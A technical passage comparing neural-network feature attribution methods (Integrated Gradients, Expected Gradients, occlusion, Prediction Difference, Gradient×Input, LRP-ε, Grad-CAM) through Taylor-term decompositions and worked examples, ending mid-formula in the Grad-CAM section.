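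In Deng and colleagues' example, x₁²x₂x₃², Integrated Gradients gives the three features 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 of the term, while the Shapley value gives each a third. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of the output change to feature 1, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider much fairer than an equal split.

Deng and colleagues also tested the formula on models trained to recognise handwritten digits, using only first- and second-order Taylor terms. The reconstructed scores differed from Integrated Gradients by 0.12% for a quadratic polynomial and 0.82% for a small network with smooth units. However, the experiment couldn't test whether the formula correctly splits interactions in proportion to the features' powers. A second-order interaction always contains two features to the first power, so each feature gets half under either a proportional or an equal split.

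### One weight per Taylor term

These weights apply to individual Taylor terms, so when an interaction effect J(S) contains several terms, a feature's share of the effect depends on the sizes of those terms, which change with the input. The Shapley value always gives each feature in S a share of 1/|S|.

Take f = x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of (0,0). Feature 1 receives ⅔ of the first term and ⅓ of the second.

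| Input | First term | Second term | Feature 1 receives | Share of J({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (3,1) | 9 | 3 | 7 | 7/12 |
| (1,3) | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5/12 |

A feature's share of an interaction effect can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when terms have opposite signs. For f = 3x₁²x₂ − 2x₁x₂² at (1,1), the interaction effect is 1. Feature 1 receives 2 − ⅔ = 4/3, and feature 2 receives 1 − 4/3 = −⅓. These scores lie outside the Harsanyi set, which allows only non-negative shares. Integrated Gradients can therefore give a feature a negative score when all the effects that involve it are positive, which the Shapley value never does.

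Sundararajan and colleagues give a sharper example of a changing share. Their function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two features, with input (1,3) and baseline (0,0). It has a kink at the baseline and so no Taylor series there, but the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both still work. Raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the whole change of 1 is an interaction, and the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so only x₁ affects the output and Integrated Gradients gives it the full 1. At (3,1), x₂ would receive the full 1 instead. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the Shapley and Integrated Gradients answers somewhat subjective.

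Using values between the baseline and the input is harder to defend for yes/no features. If x₁ is always 0 or 1, then x₁² equals x₁, so the functions 6x₁x₂ and 6x₁²x₂ make identical predictions. But their scores at (1,1) are (3,3) and (4,2). The difference comes entirely from inputs such as x₁ = 0.4, which never occur.

Integrated Gradients has a weaker symmetry property than Shapley values, whose symmetry property depends only on the function's outputs at the masked inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues require two features to get equal scores only if they have equal values and equal baselines, and swapping them leaves the entire function unchanged. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always meets this requirement. A 2:1 split for the function 6x₁²x₂ is consistent with the requirement because swapping x₁ and x₂ changes the function.

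### Dependence on the baseline

Changing the baseline changes the line from baseline to input, the distance each feature moves, and the Taylor terms. For f = x₁x₂ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the output change of 1 comes entirely from the interaction, and the scores are (½, ½). With baseline (1,0), the output still rises from 0 to 1, but feature 1 stays at 1, so the whole change is the single-feature effect of feature 2 and the scores are (0, 1). Both sets of scores satisfy completeness and use the same weights by degree.

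A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, because every Taylor term that involves it contains the factor x_i − b_i. With a black baseline, this factor favours bright pixels and gives black pixels a score of zero, however strongly the network responds to them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that with any single-colour baseline, pixels of that colour are missing from the heatmap, even when they make up the main object.

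The same article gives a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a user sets the baseline for every feature to zero. Zero is a poor stand-in for a missing measurement here, because a patient with a blood sugar level of zero would get a score of zero for that feature even though that level is fatal.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero and which contains no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope can make the network give the class "elephant" a score of zero. If that picture were the baseline, the changes could show up in the attributions. For object recognition, the researchers use a black image. For text, they set all the numbers that represent the words to zero. This isn't a valid input to the network, but they found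 that it works well because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

### Averaging over baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced Expected Gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. The method averages Integrated Gradients scores over a distribution of baselines instead of using a single baseline. They use the training data as the distribution, so a pixel's "missing" value can be any value it takes in other images.

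One can avoid calculating a full integral for each baseline by drawing a random baseline and a random α, computing the gradient at that point on the line, multiplying it by x_i − b_i, and averaging over many draws. Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for undesirable attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. One draw per example in each training step was enough, because the errors averaged out over many steps.

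In the shared form, the weights stay the same and the effects become averages. The weight κ_i/k depends only on the degrees, so it is the same for every baseline:

a_i = Σ κ_i/(κ₁ + … + κ_n) · (average of I(κ) over the baselines)

The scores now add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

Averaging over baselines is different from using the average baseline, as a picture with two white pixels and f = x₁x₂ shows. The baseline is black, (0,0), or white, (1,1), with equal probability. The black baseline gives the scores (½, ½) and the white one gives (0, 0), so Expected Gradients gives (¼, ¼). The average interaction effect is ½, and both average single-feature effects are 0. No single baseline produces this combination. The average baseline, grey at (½, ½), gives each pixel ¼ from its own effect and ⅛ from the interaction, for a score of ⅜.

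For a linear model, though, Expected Gradients gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients with the average baseline. A feature with coefficient w_i scores w_i times the difference between its value and its average baseline value, so a pixel of exactly average brightness scores zero. That is reasonable for explaining why this image's output differs from the average output, but it means that averaging over baselines can move the blind spot to a different brightness without removing it.

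The choice of baseline distribution in expected gradients matters as much as the choice of a single baseline in integrated gradients. Deng and colleagues describe Gaussian noise around the input as a common choice. In their 2020 paper, they argued that baselines should lie about equally far from the input in every feature, and that averaging over small amounts of noise achieves this. The noise stops the method from favouring white pixels, but the positive and negative differences from the input cancel on average, so every feature in a linear model has an expected score of zero. For f = x², the expected score is −σ² for every x, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Such scores measure how the function curves near the input and leave out most of what people want from an attribution.

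Modest evidence favours Expected Gradients with training data over Integrated Gradients. Erion and colleagues compared the two on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features, and Expected Gradients did better on 17. Most of the margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but they calculated it as if the 18 measures were independent, when all are variations of one procedure on the same kind of data.

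*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform random noise did better than most of the others. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of the heatmap, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random scores. Expected Gradients needed more samples than Integrated Gradients before its scores added up correctly.

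### Equal shares for images

Deng and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better than Integrated Gradients. They reason that Integrated Gradients usually gives a larger share of an interaction to pixels with larger values, such as white ones, while the Shapley value divides it equally.

The formula cited for this claim doesn't directly support it, because the weight κ_i/k depends on the pixel's exponent, not its value. For example, with f = x₁x₂, a black baseline, a white pixel of 1 and a dark pixel of 0.1, the interaction effect is 0.1, and both methods give each pixel 0.05.

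Brightness can affect the split when an interaction contains several terms. For x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂², the brighter pixel receives 7/12 of the effect when it is three times as bright as the other. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), however, the darker pixel receives the whole effect. Whether the brighter pixel usually gains depends on which kinds of interaction trained image classifiers contain, and Deng and colleagues offer no measurements of this.

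The better-known brightness bias comes from the size of the effects, and the Shapley value shares it. If a pixel and its baseline are both black, switching from one to the other changes nothing, so the pixel's Shapley value is zero too. In f = x₁ + x₂, a white pixel of 1 and a dark pixel of 0.1 score 1 and 0.1 under both methods. In 2021, Deng and colleagues proposed averaging the Shapley value over baselines too. Someone worried that a black dog's pixels get too little credit should therefore change the baseline before changing the rule for dividing interactions.

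## Occlusion methods

Occlusion methods replace part of the input with baseline values and use the resulting fall in the output as that part's score. In the running example, replacing one feature at a time gives scores of 9, 7 and 2. These add up to 18, although the output rises by only 12 from the baseline to the input.

### One feature at a time

Occlusion-1 sets feature i to its baseline value and leaves every other feature as it is:

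a_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i set to b_i)

In the running example, the output is 3 without feature 1, 5 without feature 2 and 10 without feature 3. Subtracting each from the intact input's output of 12 gives attributions of 9, 7 and 2. The method needs one run for the intact input and one for each feature, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 50,177 runs, far fewer than exact Shapley values require.

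The allocation weights follow from the split of f(x) into effects. Setting feature i to its baseline removes every effect that involves i and leaves all the others unchanged. The fall in output is therefore

a_i = ψ(i) + Σ J(S), summed over all sets S of two or more features that contain i

In the shared form, w(i,S) is 1 if feature i is in S and 0 otherwise. Deng and colleagues prove this by checking which Taylor terms remain when feature i is covered. Like the Shapley value result, this one also holds for ReLU networks.

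Random orders of arrival give another way to see the weight of 1. Under the Shapley value, a feature collects an interaction effect only when it arrives after all the other members of the set. Occlusion-1 always puts the feature it is scoring last, so each of the |S| members collects the whole effect. Adding up the scores gives

a₁ + … + a_n = f(x) − f(b) + Σ (|S| − 1)·J(S)

The sum of the attributions counts each interaction effect once for every feature involved, so it counts an interaction between two features twice and one among ten features ten times. The only interaction effect in the running example is 6, and counting it twice produces the surplus of 6.

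The total can also be too small, because interaction effects can be negative. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the interaction effect of −1 cancels each feature's own effect of 1. Both features score 0, although together they raise the output by 1.

Something similar may happen in images. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from a handwritten zero in order of their scores, the output fell faster at first with Occlusion-1 than with Integrated Gradients. After about 20 pixels, it had fallen further with Integrated Gradients. They suggest that removing a single pixel from the middle of the picture has little effect, while removing several together lowers the output. Negative interaction effects would produce this pattern.

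They also tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing several features at once. A method has the property they call Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set add up to the fall in output when all n are removed. Occlusion-1 has Sensitivity-1 by definition, and completeness is the case where n covers all the features. For other values of n, the running example has no clear winner:

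| Features removed | Fall in output | Sum of Occlusion-1 scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 11 | 11 | 8 |

Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they studied has the property for every n unless the model is linear. In their experiments on images and text, the correlation between summed Occlusion-1 scores and the actual fall in output decreased steadily as n grew. They recommend Occlusion-1 for finding the few most important features and other methods for capturing effects that many features produce together.

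### Patches

Covering whole regions predates covering single features. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

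Deng and colleagues define Occlusion-patch for an image divided into separate patches. Every pixel in a patch P gets the same score, which is the fall in output when all of P takes its baseline value:

a_i = Σ ψ(k) + Σ J(S)

The first sum runs over all features k in P, and the second over all sets S that share at least one feature with P.

Suppose features 1 and 3 of the running example form a patch. Covering both leaves an output of 1, so each feature gets a score of 11. This score is the sum of feature 1's own effect of 3, feature 3's own effect of 2, and the interaction effect of 6 between features 1 and 2. Feature 3's score therefore includes an interaction it has no part in, whereas Occlusion-1 gave it a score of 2.

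If each patch gets a single score, the method is Occlusion-1 with patches as features. An interaction then counts once for every patch that contains at least one of its features. With {1,3} as one patch and {2} as another, the patch scores are 11 and 7, which again add up to 18. With {1,2} and {3}, they are 10 and 2, which add up to the correct 12 because the interaction fits inside one patch. Larger patches therefore tend to reduce repeated counting, but they make the map coarser. A single patch over the whole image would get a score of exactly f(x) − f(b), which doesn't distinguish between any two pixels.

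A grey square also adds edges to the picture, and the network may react to those. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* mentions a proposal to improve on this by filling the removed area with plausible content from a generative model.

### Prediction Difference

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced Prediction Difference in 2008. It estimates the prediction without feature i by replacing the feature with each of its possible values and averaging the resulting predictions, weighted by how common each value is in the data.

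*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) replaces a pixel with values drawn from a distribution that depends on the surrounding pixels. A pixel then gets a high score only if it matters to the prediction and its value is hard to infer from its neighbours. In the paper's images, this concentrated the scores around the object more than sampling without regard to the neighbours did.

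They also replace small windows of pixels, because they expected a network to be fairly robust to the loss of a single pixel. To their surprise, removing just one did have a measurable effect. The windows overlap, and each pixel's score is the average over all the windows that contain it. With 10-by-10-pixel windows and ten samples per window, one image took about 20 minutes on AlexNet and 70 minutes on the larger VGG network.

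Deng and colleagues analyse a simpler version, which replaces one feature at a time and averages the fall in output:

a_i = average of [f(x) − f(x with x_i set to b_i)] over random values of b_i

This is an average of Occlusion-1 scores, so each score again includes the full effect of every interaction involving the feature. The original method differs in two ways that affect the weights.

First, windows have the same problem as patches. If we put the three features of the running example in a row, use the windows {1,2} and {2,3}, and replace features with zero, the output falls by 10 for the first window and 9 for the second, so the features score 10, 9.5 and 9. Most of feature 3's score again comes from effects that do not involve it.

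The original scores for class probabilities are also differences in log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the probability p is 0.9, and replacing the feature leaves it at 0.9 half the time and lowers it to 0.5 the other half. The method averages the probabilities first, giving 0.7, so the log-odds fall by 1.95. Averaging the falls in log-odds instead gives 1.58, and only this second calculation is an average of Occlusion-1 scores. For outputs that are not probabilities, Zintgraf and colleagues use plain differences, which fit the formula of Deng and colleagues.

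Attribution maps also depend on which of the network's outputs they explain. For a photograph of an elephant, the network's top three classes were all elephant subspecies. Zintgraf and colleagues found that the maps for these classes looked similar when they explained the class scores just before the network turns them into probabilities. The maps for the probabilities differed, and showed that the ears were decisive. A probability can fall because the score of a rival class rises, even if the evidence for the original class is unchanged.

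### The same scores from the other end

In 2021, Deng and colleagues described Occlusion-1 as a method without interactions. In 2023, they described it as one that gives every interaction in full to each feature involved, and they changed their assessment of its faults accordingly. Both descriptions are correct for the same method. They differ only because the 2021 analysis used the input as the expansion point and the 2023 analysis used the baseline.

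In the 2021 proof, the Taylor expansion is around the input, and only feature i changes to its baseline value. The other features stay at their input values, so their distance from the expansion point is zero. Every Taylor term that contains one of them is therefore zero, including every interaction. Only the single-feature effect of i, measured from the input, remains.

To see this in the running example, let u_i be the distance that feature i has moved from its actual value towards the baseline, so that x_i = 1 − u_i. Substituting into f and collecting terms gives the fall in output:

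15u₁ − 6u₁² + 8u₂ − u₂² + 2u₃ − 12u₁u₂ + 6u₁²u₂

At the baseline, each u_i is 1. The two expansions then divide the same change of 12 as follows.

| Features involved | Effect from the baseline | Effect from the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | −12 + 6 = −6 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Measured from the input, the single-feature effects are the Occlusion-1 scores 9, 7 and 2. The interaction effect is now −6, because removing feature 1 already destroys the joint contribution, and removing feature 2 afterwards cannot destroy it again. Occlusion-1 leaves out this negative interaction, so its scores sum to 6 too much. When effects are measured from the baseline, the same surplus arises because Occlusion-1 counts an interaction of 6 twice.

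When more than two features interact, starting the expansion from the full room instead of an empty one adds interaction effects among smaller groups of features, rather than simply changing the interaction's sign. The study-room function, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, has one interaction effect when the expansion starts from an empty room. Starting from the full room, the single-feature effects are 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp. Each of the three pairs has an interaction effect of −2, and all three objects together have one of 2, so the total is still 5.

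The patch {1,3} scores 11 whether measured from the input or the baseline. Measured from the input, the score is the sum of feature 1's effect of 9 and feature 3's effect of 2, with no interaction. Feature 3 still receives 9 points that come from feature 1, but they no longer count as part of an interaction.

The experiments do not show which description is better. When Deng and colleagues ran their handwritten-digit test on Occlusion-1, both versions were exact for a quadratic polynomial. On the small networks, the error was 0.05% for the expansion at the input and 2.46% for the expansion at the baseline. Most of that gap probably comes from the error formulas, since only the earlier one, used for the expansion at the input, squares the distances. The square root of 0.05% is about 2.2%, which is close to 2.46%.

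Neither the Shapley value nor Integrated Gradients changes its rule for dividing interactions when effects are measured from the input instead of the baseline. Measured from the input, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so feature 1 scores 9 − 3 = 6 and feature 2 scores 7 − 3 = 4, as before. Integrated Gradients splits −12u₁u₂ equally and 6u₁²u₂ in the ratio 2:1, so feature 1 scores 9 − 6 + 4 = 7 and feature 2 scores 7 − 6 + 2 = 3.

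For Integrated Gradients, only the weights on individual Taylor terms stay the same. Measured from the baseline, the interaction effect is 6 and feature 1 receives 4, or ⅔ of it. Measured from the input, the effect is −6 and feature 1 receives −2, or ⅓. The Shapley value gives feature 1 half of the effect in both cases.

Both rules still hold because the methods treat the input and the baseline alike. Switching features off in a random order goes through the same steps as switching them on in the opposite order, and a straight line covers the same points in both directions. Occlusion-1, however, always starts from the input. The reverse method would start from the baseline and switch on one feature at a time, which gives the scores 3, 1 and 2. Those scores contain no interactions when measured from the baseline, but all of them when measured from the input.

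### Baselines that the method never uses

Calculating feature 1's Occlusion-1 score requires a baseline value for feature 1 only. In the average-slope formula of Ancona and colleagues, only the feature being scored moves from zero to its actual value. In the running example, x₂ stays at 1, so the slope for feature 1 is 3 + 12x₁ and its average is 9, and the calculation doesn't use a baseline for feature 2.

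Splitting the 9 into a single-feature effect and an interaction effect requires a baseline for feature 2. If that baseline is c, feature 1 alone raises the output by 3 + 6c, and the remaining 6 − 6c is the interaction effect.

| Baseline of feature 2 | Single-feature effect of 1 | Interaction effect | Occlusion-1 score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| ½ | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
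| 2 | 15 | −6 | 9 |

The 2023 description corresponds to the first row and the 2021 description to the third, where feature 2 stays at its actual value. Whoever writes the decomposition chooses the row, and any choice is consistent with the outputs that Occlusion-1 computes for feature 1. The Shapley value, however, depends on feature 2's baseline, because computing it involves running the network with feature 2 set to that baseline. Raising the baseline from 0 to ½ changes feature 1's Shapley value from 6 to 7.5.

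Prediction Difference leaves the choice of baseline even more open, because it samples values only for feature i when scoring that feature. Deng and colleagues need a baseline value for every feature in their proof, so they assume that all features share one constant baseline value, b₁ = b₂ = … = b_n. Each value sampled for feature i then also serves as the baseline of every other feature.

Suppose the samples for feature 1 are 0 and ½, with equal probability. Its Occlusion-1 scores are 9 and 6, so its Prediction Difference score is their average, 7.5. If feature 2's baseline always equals the value sampled for feature 1, as the proof assumes, 3.375 of this score is single-feature effect and 4.125 is interaction. If feature 2's baseline is always 0, the two parts are 2.25 and 5.25. If feature 2's baseline is its actual value, the whole 7.5 is single-feature effect.

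The shared value is especially awkward when features have different units or distributions. In a spreadsheet of ages and incomes, for example, an income sampled as a baseline makes no sense as an age. The shared-value assumption also allows two scores to use different sizes for the same interaction. If the replacement for feature 2 is always 0 while feature 1 still draws from 0 and ½, the interaction between them averages 4.125 in feature 1's score but 6 in feature 2's.

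The proof doesn't need this assumption. One can draw a complete baseline point, taking each feature's value from that feature's own distribution. Feature 1's score depends only on the value drawn for feature 1, so it remains 7.5, and feature 2's remains 7 for the same reason. The interaction effect now averages 5.25 in both scores, with single-feature effects of 2.25 and 1.75. The scores don't depend on whether the values for different features vary together or independently, but their split into single-feature and interaction effects does.

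## Gradient×Input, LRP-ε and Grad-CAM

Gradient×Input estimates the fall in output that Occlusion-1 measures. It uses only the slope at the input, as if the output kept changing at the same rate until the feature reached zero:

a_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, where ∂f/∂x_i is the slope at x

In the running example, the slopes at (1,1,1) are 15, 8 and 2. Every feature has the value 1, so these are also the scores. They add up to 25, although the output rises by only 12 from the baseline to the input.

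Gradient×Input takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. According to Ancona and colleagues, multiplying the gradient by the input was introduced to make heatmaps sharper. The multiplication also fixes the baseline at zero, since x_i is the feature's distance from zero.

### First-order terms at the input

Deng and colleagues prove that each Gradient×Input score is a single first-order term, and they fault the method for ignoring all the higher-order ones. The proof expands f at the input, unlike most of the paper's other proofs and its general definition of a Taylor term. A reader who applies that definition to the theorem gets the wrong scores:

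| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order terms at the input (Gradient×Input) | 15 | 8 | 2 | 25 |
| First-order terms at the baseline | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Occlusion-1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 18 |

With the expansion at the input, Gradient×Input is a linear approximation of Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 returns the full single-feature effects, 15 − 6 = 9 and 8 − 1 = 7, while Gradient×Input keeps only the 15 and the 8. Both methods leave out the interaction of −6. The terms that Gradient×Input drops add up to −6 − 1 − 6 = −13, which equals 12 − 25.

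Gradient×Input and Occlusion-1 should therefore agree when the slope barely changes as a single feature goes to zero. Ancona and colleagues found an example in a small digit-recognition network with tanh units, where Gradient×Input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods did.

The numerical test in the 2023 paper adds no support for the theorem. Deng and colleagues report an error of exactly zero for Gradient×Input on a quadratic polynomial and on a small network with sigmoid units. They describe the test as using expansions at the baseline, but that would have left some error, because the slopes there differ from those at the input. They almost certainly expanded at the input instead. In that case, the theorem's formula is the same expression as the method's definition, so the error had to be zero.

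### Counting each term by its degree

To compare Gradient×Input with the Shapley value or Integrated Gradients, one needs its weights on the same effects, measured from the baseline. They follow from a rule of school calculus. Differentiating x₁²x₂ with respect to x₁ gives 2x₁x₂, and multiplying by x₁ gives 2x₁²x₂, which is the original term times 2. In general, multiplying a term's derivative by the feature returns the term times that feature's power. With a baseline of zero, and as long as the Taylor series converges in a region around the input, the score is

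a_i = Σ κ_i · I(κ), summed over all Taylor terms

The allocation weight of feature i in each term is κ_i. In the running example:

| Term | Value | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 | Times counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂² | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6x₁²x₂ | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2x₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **15** | **8** | **2** | |

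Gradient×Input counts each term as many times as its total degree, so the 6 is counted three times. Integrated Gradients splits each term in the same ratio but divides by the total degree, so each term is counted once. Occlusion-1 also counts interactions repeatedly, but only once per feature involved, and it never inflates a single-feature effect, whereas Gradient×Input gives feature 2 a contribution of 2 from an effect of 1.

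Counting a term several times can also make the score too small, because terms of opposite sign can cancel. For example, the function f = 1 − e^(−x) rises from 0 and levels off near 1. At x = 5 the single-feature effect is 0.993, but Gradient×Input gives 5·e^(−5), or about 0.034. The Taylor terms of this function alternate in sign, and multiplying each by its degree makes them cancel almost completely. Integrated Gradients was designed to correct this failure on functions that level off.

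The weights have to apply to separate Taylor terms. The functions x₂ and x₂² both go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so both have a single-feature effect of 1, but their Gradient×Input scores are 1 and 2. No single weight on that effect can produce both scores, because they depend on the slope at x, which the effect doesn't determine.

In an expansion around the baseline, Gradient×Input includes every term but counts most of them too often, whereas in an expansion around the input it leaves out the curvature and the interactions.

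### LRP-ε

LRP-ε starts with the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron j receives z_j = Σ_i w_ij·x_i + s_j, where the x_i are now the outputs of the layer below, the w_ij are weights and s_j is a constant called the bias. The neuron then outputs h(z_j), where h is its activation function, for instance ReLU. If the neuron has a score of a_j, it passes this part of it to neuron i below:

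w_ij·x_i / (z_j ± ε) · a_j

The small number ε has the same sign as z_j and prevents division by zero. Each neuron's score is the sum of the parts it receives from the layer above, and the scores at the input are the attributions.

The top neuron's score is its own output, h(z), so when ε is negligible, LRP-ε passes w_i·x_i·h(z)/z to input i. Gradient×Input gives w_i·x_i·h′(z), which differs only in using the slope h′(z) instead of the ratio h(z)/z. Ancona and colleagues extend this to any number of layers by induction. The gradient of a network is a sum over all paths from a feature to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. LRP-ε sums over the same paths but uses ratios instead of slopes.

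For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are equal. If z is positive, the neuron outputs z and both are 1. If z is negative, the neuron outputs 0 and both are 0. LRP-ε and Gradient×Input therefore give identical scores, a result that Ancona and colleagues credit to two earlier papers from 2016.

Consider a single ReLU neuron, f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), at the input (1,1), where z = 2 and the output is 2. LRP-ε gives feature 1 a score of 2/2 · 2 = 2 and feature 2 a score of 1/2 · 2 = 1. Gradient×Input gives the same scores, because the slopes are 2 and 1 and both inputs are 1. The scores add up to 3 although the output rises by only 2, because the bias's share of −1 is not assigned to either feature.

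The equality also needs a small ε. With ε = 0.5, the denominator becomes 2.5 and the scores shrink to 1.6 and 0.8. Scores shrink most at neurons with z near zero, so in a deep network a large ε changes the features' relative scores as well as their total.

With other activation functions, LRP-ε differs from Gradient×Input. For tanh, which passes through zero and levels off at 1, the ratio h(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. A single tanh neuron without a bias and with z = 2 outputs 0.964. The LRP-ε scores add up to exactly this output, while the Gradient×Input scores add up to 0.141.

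Sigmoid and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, cause problems for LRP-ε because they don't output zero at z = 0. At z = 0.01, a sigmoid neuron outputs about 0.5, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with either function, and that the scores were concentrated on a few features.

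### Taylor terms in a ReLU network

Deng and colleagues combine the equality with their theorem on Gradient×Input and conclude that LRP-ε also keeps only first-order terms. However, the equality requires ReLU, and ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks. Deng and colleagues suggest softplus as a smooth substitute, but it is one of the functions for which LRP-ε breaks down. For any fixed nonzero z, a very sharp softplus has nearly the same slope and ratio as ReLU, so the argument can hold approximately. It still fails for neurons with z close to zero, where only ε limits the ratio.

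Near the input (1,1), the single neuron f from before is exactly the linear function 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its higher derivatives there are zero, so Gradient×Input ignores no higher-order terms. The scores still sum to 1 more than the output change, because f has a kink between the input and the baseline that keeps its output at 0 where the linear function would reach −1.

The neuron is off near the baseline (0,0), so every derivative of f is zero there. Weighting the terms by κ_i therefore gives scores of 0 and 0, but the actual scores are 2 and 1. The Harsanyi dividends still exist. Feature 1 alone raises the output by 1, feature 2 alone doesn't change it, and their interaction adds 1. But no fixed rule turns these dividends into Gradient×Input scores, for the same reason as in the example of x₂ and x₂².

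The successive papers show the same uncertainty. In 2020, Deng and colleagues wrote that LRP-ε includes higher-order terms and so has a low approximation error, while Gradient×Input omits them and has a high one. In the same paper, they left LRP-ε out of the experiments because they considered it equivalent to Gradient×Input. From 2021 on, they put both methods in the first-order group. Each description of LRP-ε fits a different activation function. With tanh, the ratio h(z)/z captures the curve between 0 and z, whereas with ReLU, LRP-ε gives the same scores as Gradient×Input.

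### Networks without biases

In one important class of networks, Gradient×Input has none of these faults. Take a ReLU network and remove the bias from every neuron. If the whole input is now multiplied by a positive number α, every z in the first layer is multiplied by α as well. No z changes sign, so the same neurons stay on, and all their outputs grow by the factor α. The next layer behaves in the same way, and so on up to the output:

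f(αx) = α·f(x)

The same neurons are active all along the line from zero to x, so the gradient is constant on that line, except at zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages the gradient along this line, so it gives the same scores as Gradient×Input. Gradient×Input therefore also satisfies completeness, and its scores add up to f(x) because f(0) is zero.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general version. A function is homogeneous of degree k if f(αx) = α^k·f(x) for every positive α. Its gradient at αx is α^(k−1) times its gradient at x, and the integral of α^(k−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so for k of at least 1, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals Gradient×Input divided by k. The weights by degree give the same result for polynomials, because every term of a homogeneous polynomial has total degree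 k. For 6x₁²x₂ on its own, k is 3, and the scores are (12, 6) for Gradient×Input and (4, 2) for Integrated Gradients.

A bias-free ReLU network has k = 1 but need not be linear. For example, min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which uses no biases. At (1,3), its slopes are 1 and 0, so Gradient×Input gives the scores 1 and 0, as does Integrated Gradients. Measured from the zero baseline, the output change of 1 is entirely an interaction effect. Gradient×Input therefore attributes this interaction to x₁, although the method is supposed to ignore interactions.

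Hesse and colleagues tested how much the biases matter in practice by training three image classifiers on ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories), each once with biases and once without. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images whose correct category is among the network's top five predictions. The last two columns give the average relative difference between Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients.

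| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from approximating the integral. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points, but the two methods agreed only without biases and gave very different scores with them. An ordinary ReLU network with biases is evidently far from the ideal case, even when its predictions are almost as good without them.

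Hesse and colleagues wanted scores quick enough to use during training, the same aim that led Erion and colleagues to Expected Gradients. In one experiment, they trained small networks to predict from medical survey data whether a person would be alive ten years later, with a penalty that encouraged attributions to concentrate on few features. Expected Gradients needed about 32 sampled baselines per example to match the bias-free networks with Gradient×Input, and did slightly better with more. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long.

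In a homogeneous network, multiplying an image by 0.3 lowers its contrast and multiplies every class score by 0.3, so the order of the scores stays the same. The bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy as contrast fell, while the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply.

However, the activation functions must be ReLU or a similar function with one slope on each side of zero, and pooling must take an average or select a value by rank, such as the maximum. The network must also have no biases, so it always outputs zero for a zero input, which may be wrong for the task. The baseline can only be zero. Hesse and colleagues advise first checking whether a model can do without its biases.

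### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from an internal layer of a convolutional image classifier. Each convolutional layer outputs grids called feature maps, one for each pattern it detects across the image. Each cell in a map holds a number, called the activation, that measures how strongly the pattern appears at that location. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer.

Let A_k(p) be the activation of map k at location p, and y the class score. Grad-CAM gives each map one weight, c_k, which is the average over all locations of the slope ∂y/∂A_k(p). The score of location p is then

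a(p) = ReLU( Σ_k c_k·A_k(p) )

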